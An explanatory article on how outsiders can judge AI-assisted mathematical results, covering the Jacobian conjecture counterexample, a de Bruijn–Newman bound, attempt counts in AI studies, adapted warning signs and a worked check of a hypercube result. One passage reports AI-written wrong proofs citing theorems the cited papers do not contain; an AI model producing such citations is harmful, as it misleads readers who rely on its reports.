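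None of these checks requires trust in Alpöge, Anthropic or Claude. *A five-variable counterexample to the Hessian conjecture* (2026), which uses the map to disprove a related conjecture, relies on the announcement only for the formula and its origin. Asking a chatbot does not count as a check. In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, Cook (2026) describes asking Claude, soon after the announcement, what mathematicians had believed before the counterexample, and Claude wrongly replied that nobody had found one.

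The certificate doesn't settle the two-dimensional case, which is still open, or explain why the cancellation happens. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, Terence Tao counts 1,299 coefficients that have to vanish, while a polynomial of this degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. He concludes that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the map.

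Tao then explains the map as a disguised form of polynomial multiplication. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic, and a typical cubic is a product of three linear factors. Any of the three can be the linear polynomial, with the other two multiplied to give the quadratic, so three different pairs give the same cubic, which is why three points have the same image. Tao still calls one step of the construction a miracle for which he has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation.

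Van den Essen (2026), in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, shows how a person could have found essentially the same map. Van den Essen, who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, started from a simple third coordinate, x + x²y + x³z, and looked for two others that would make the coefficients of z² and z vanish, trying the simplest option first. He chose this third coordinate partly because it has x as a factor. No coordinate of an invertible polynomial map can be factored like this, so he knew any map he completed would be a counterexample. Alpöge's F₃ also has x as a factor, which gives a second way to see that his map has no polynomial inverse.

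### Millions of certificates and a written argument

*A new ceiling for Λ* (Gomila, 2026) also provides certificates, but they cover only part of the proof. Jude Gomila claims that the de Bruijn–Newman constant Λ is at most 0.1787854, below the best published bound of 0.2. According to MathWorld, he directed the work himself and used Claude and ChatGPT.

Gomila reports 3,149,013 + 883 + 1 interval certificates. Interval arithmetic replaces each rounded number in a calculation with a range that is certain to contain the true value. If the range for a function over a small window excludes zero, the function has no zeros in that window. The certificates fit into a criterion from the Polymath collaboration about the functions H_τ, whose stray zeros move toward the horizontal axis as τ increases. The argument has three parts:

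1. Below a certain height, an earlier computation has already shown that all the zeros of ζ are on the critical line.
2. At that height there is a barrier. No stray zero crosses it while τ increases from 0 to some value τ₀.
3. Beyond the barrier, H_τ₀ has no zeros more than a distance y₀ from the axis. About 3.1 million windows cover a long finite stretch, and a written lemma covers everything beyond it.

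Together these give Λ ≤ τ₀ + y₀²/2. Gomila's bound is 129/800 + 87,677/5,000,000, which fits this formula if τ₀ = 0.16125 and y₀ ≈ 0.187.

An outsider can add the two fractions and, with enough computing time, rerun the public code. But a successful run shows only that certain expressions stay away from zero in certain windows. Someone still has to prove that those expressions are close enough to H_τ, that the windows leave no gaps and that the lemma holds to infinity. If there were a mistake in any of these proofs, the bound would be unproved even though every certificate was valid. In the Jacobian example, by contrast, the whole proof is a single polynomial identity and a few fractions.

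The review status is hard for an outsider to interpret. Gomila links to an "independent review" dated 28 July, but MathWorld lists his bound as unreviewed. MathWorld also lists an unreviewed claim of 0.1875 by Mosaic Intelligence from 3 July, seven weeks before Gomila announced an improvement on 0.2. His bound is about 0.021 lower than the published record but only about 0.009 lower than Mosaic's claim. Later unreviewed claims go as low as 0.108.

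The November proof of the Riemann hypothesis confirms all these upper bounds, but it doesn't show that Gomila's argument was sound.

### How many problems did the system attempt?

Suppose one company's AI system solves 10 of the 20 problems it attempts, and another's solves 10 of 1,000. If each company publishes only its ten solutions, the announcements look the same. The number of attempts doesn't affect whether a checked theorem is true, but readers need it to judge the system that found the theorem. Reports of AI successes often leave this number out. Tao told Quanta Magazine that current models achieve "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures".

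Some studies do give the full count:

| Study | Problems attempted | How people or models chose them | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | 67 | Mathematicians picked them from several fields | 23 small improvements, 36 ties |
| OEIS Open, 2026 | 492 | A model picked them from 2,649 | 147 solved at $50 per attempt |
| *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, 2026 | 200 | At random from recent papers | 125 claimed solutions |

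AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system that writes and improves programs to search for mathematical constructions. Tested on 67 problems, it improved on the best known solution for 23, matched it for 36, and fell short on eight. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the four mathematicians involved, thinks a specialist could have obtained any one of the results in a few months. His team needed a day or two for each, often without being experts in the field. If only the 23 improvements had been announced, readers would not have known how often the system matched existing work or fell short of it.

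*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) gave several models Lean versions of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences and asked them to prove or disprove each one. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 147, or 30 per cent. A second checker reduced that to 144, mainly because five of the Lean statements had an unusual defect. With $200 per attempt, Claude Fable 5 solved 44 of a random subset of 100.

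These conjectures are much easier to settle than famous ones. The model that selected them had instructions to avoid famous problems. For 47 per cent of the conjectures, the encyclopedia's entry on the underlying sequence lists no links or references. One mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37 per cent of them. Some of the Lean statements may also be misformalized, which probably makes them easier to settle.

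A summary of costs can easily leave out failures. Adamczewski reports an average cost of $10 per solved conjecture for Claude Opus 4.8, with a maximum below the $50 limit, so the average seems to count only the successful attempts. If the 345 failed attempts each used their full $50, the total cost was about $127 per solution.

The random sample comes from *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026), which took one conjecture from each of 200 recent papers. GPT-5.6 Sol tried all 200, a stronger version tried those that remained, and GPT-6 Astra Pro tried the ones still left. The models produced 70 claimed counterexamples and 55 claimed proofs. Of these 125 results, 82 came from the first attempt, 26 from the second and 17 from the third.

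No expert checked the 125 claims, so they don't show that AI can settle 62.5 per cent of new conjectures. A fresh copy of the same model reviewed each claim and accepted 84 per cent, or about 105. Many of the accepted answers were also less interesting than they sound. The models classified about 60 per cent of the accepted counterexamples from the first two attempts as standard examples that a specialist would know to try. One counterexample was a graph with a single vertex, a case the conjecture may never have been meant to cover.

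### Warning signs in fluent text

In 2008 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published "Ten signs a claimed mathematical breakthrough is wrong", a list for quickly deciding which papers were worth reading. Several of his signs depend on how amateurs used to write, so they are less useful for judging text from a language model.

| Aaronson's sign, paraphrased | How useful it is for AI text |
|---|---|
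| The authors didn't use TeX, the standard typesetting system | Useless, because models write TeX fluently |
| The authors misunderstand the question | Very useful |
| The method would also prove something stronger, perhaps something false | Very useful |
| The result conflicts with a known impossibility theorem | Very useful |
| The claims become vaguer toward the end | Weak, because many wrong AI proofs stay confident |
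| The paper starts on technical details without presenting a new idea | Weak, because correct AI proofs often do this too |
| The paper doesn't build on earlier work | Weak, because models can add citations to anything |
| Much of the paper covers standard material | Weak, because correct AI proofs also spell out routine steps |
| The paper dwells on practical or philosophical consequences | Weak, because a prompt can remove this |
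| The techniques look too simple for the problem | Risky, because the Jacobian counterexample is elementary |

The three signs that still work concern the mathematics instead of the writing. An outsider can look for the first by comparing the theorem with the conjecture. Checking the other two usually takes some help, but the questions to ask are simple.

Michael Atiyah's claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2018 shows how to test whether an argument would also prove something false. Atiyah, a Fields medallist, presented a five-page paper whose core took about 15 lines. A polemical blog post, *Nice try but I am now 99% confident that Atiyah's proof of* (2018), objects that the argument never uses the primes. The post modifies the zeta function ζ by removing four zeros from the critical line and adding four at 0.4 ± 9i and 0.6 ± 9i. The new function has the same mirror symmetry as ζ,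 but four of its zeros are off the line. If Atiyah's argument applies equally well to this function, the argument must be wrong.

The post's author admits that he doesn't understand Atiyah's main construction, so his objection isn't a complete refutation. But anyone can use it to test a claimed proof of the hypothesis, by asking which step uses a property that ζ has and this altered function lacks. Similarly, anyone can ask which step gets past a known barrier.

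One warning sign in AI-written proofs that isn't on Aaronson's list is a theorem that the cited paper doesn't contain. In the First Proof tests, several wrong answers relied on such a theorem for their hardest step. An outsider can open the cited paper and look for a theorem with the same conditions and conclusion. Finding it doesn't make the proof correct, but if it isn't there, the author needs to explain the citation.

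### How to question an expert

A reviewer gets more useful answers from an expert by asking four narrower questions than by asking "Is this a breakthrough?" The answer to that question can mix up whether the result is true, how hard it was to prove and whether the expert likes it.

A reviewer can first ask what the best previous result was, and whether it was published or only claimed. For Gomila's bound, a good answer would include both the published 0.2 and the unreviewed 0.1875. It also helps to ask how many people had seriously tried to improve the record.

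The reviewer can then ask an expert to explain the new idea in a sentence or two. For the Jacobian counterexample, an expert could say that the map is polynomial multiplication in disguise. An expert who can describe only the size of the improvement should say so instead of guessing at the idea, since the proof may still contain one that nobody has identified yet.

The third question to ask an expert is what was known to block the usual methods, and how the proof avoids it. If nobody knew of a barrier, the expert can explain why earlier attempts failed. If the answer is vague, the reviewer has reason to ask another specialist before relying on the result.

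Finally, a reviewer can ask what the expert personally checked, and in which version of the manuscript. Reading the abstract, following the main steps, checking every line and running the code provide very different kinds of support. Alexander Dunn's endorsement in October, for example, covered OpenAI's 11/12 half-plane result but not the stronger 7/8 result. The reviewer can also ask whether the expert helped with the work or is paid by the company behind it.

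### A worked review: hypercubes among card shuffles

On 3 January 2026, Jordan Ellenberg, Nicolás Libedinsky, David Plaza, José Simental and Geordie Williamson posted a preprint about a pattern they had found with AlphaEvolve. Quanta Magazine later described it in an article about AI's growing role in mathematics. Williamson said the structure had been "sitting there for 50 years in front of our nose".

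The pattern concerns the different orders of n cards. One order is below another in what mathematicians call the Bruhat order if you can get from the first to the second by repeatedly swapping two cards, each time moving the higher card to the left. Two such orders and all the orders between them form a Bruhat interval. According to Quanta, the team found that when n is a power of 2, certain intervals have the structure of a hypercube, which is a cube in any number of dimensions.

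The researchers had originally been looking for the largest possible value of the d-invariant, which measures how complicated an interval is. The preprint therefore reports a discovery about a well-studied object, and the article doesn't present it as the answer to the original question or as progress on a named conjecture.

A reviewer can check how much the AI contributed. AlphaEvolve ran overnight and produced about 50 lines of Python. Ellenberg noticed that the program shrank to about five lines when n was a power of 2, and the mathematicians then recognised the hypercubes by studying the intervals. Saying that AI discovered the hypercubes would therefore leave out an important human step.

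**A check by hand.** Four is a power of 2, and four cards have only 24 orders. The interval from 1324 to 4231 contains 16 of them:

| Swaps from the bottom | Orders |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1324 |
| 1 | 1342, 1423, 2314, 3124 |
| 2 | 1432, 2341, 2413, 3142, 3214, 4123 |
| 3 | 2431, 3241, 4132, 4213 |
| 4 | 4231 |

A four-dimensional cube has 16 corners, which form levels of 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 counting upward from one corner. The interval's connections also match the cube's. Each order in the middle row is above exactly two of the four orders that are one swap from the bottom, and each possible pair occurs once. For example, 1432 is above 1342 and 1423. Each order in the next row is above three of the four, and each possible combination occurs once. This interval is therefore a four-dimensional cube.

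A reviewer could check a small case by computer. Eight cards have 40,320 orders, so a short program could test an interval if the preprint gives its two ends. Sixteen cards have about 21 trillion orders, too many to list in practice. The claim covers every power of 2, so beyond the first few cases it depends on a written proof, which a specialist has to check.

A reviewer can check who is vouching for the result. Quanta's article quotes Libedinsky, Ellenberg and Williamson on it, but all three co-wrote the preprint. They know the subject well but aren't independent reviewers. The article quotes no outside specialist on this result.

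The result is probably correct and looks like a real but modest contribution. Five specialists signed it, the program behind it is short enough to study, and the four-card case shows that such cubes exist. It would be inaccurate to describe it as a solved conjecture or as work the AI did alone.

An outsider still doesn't know whether the general proof has passed peer review, whether an older paper contains the same cubes, or whether the cubes help with the original question about the d-invariant. An outsider also doesn't know how many searches failed. Williamson says that most of his experiments with language models don't work. AlphaEvolve isn't open to the public, so outsiders can't repeat the search to find out how lucky that night's run was.
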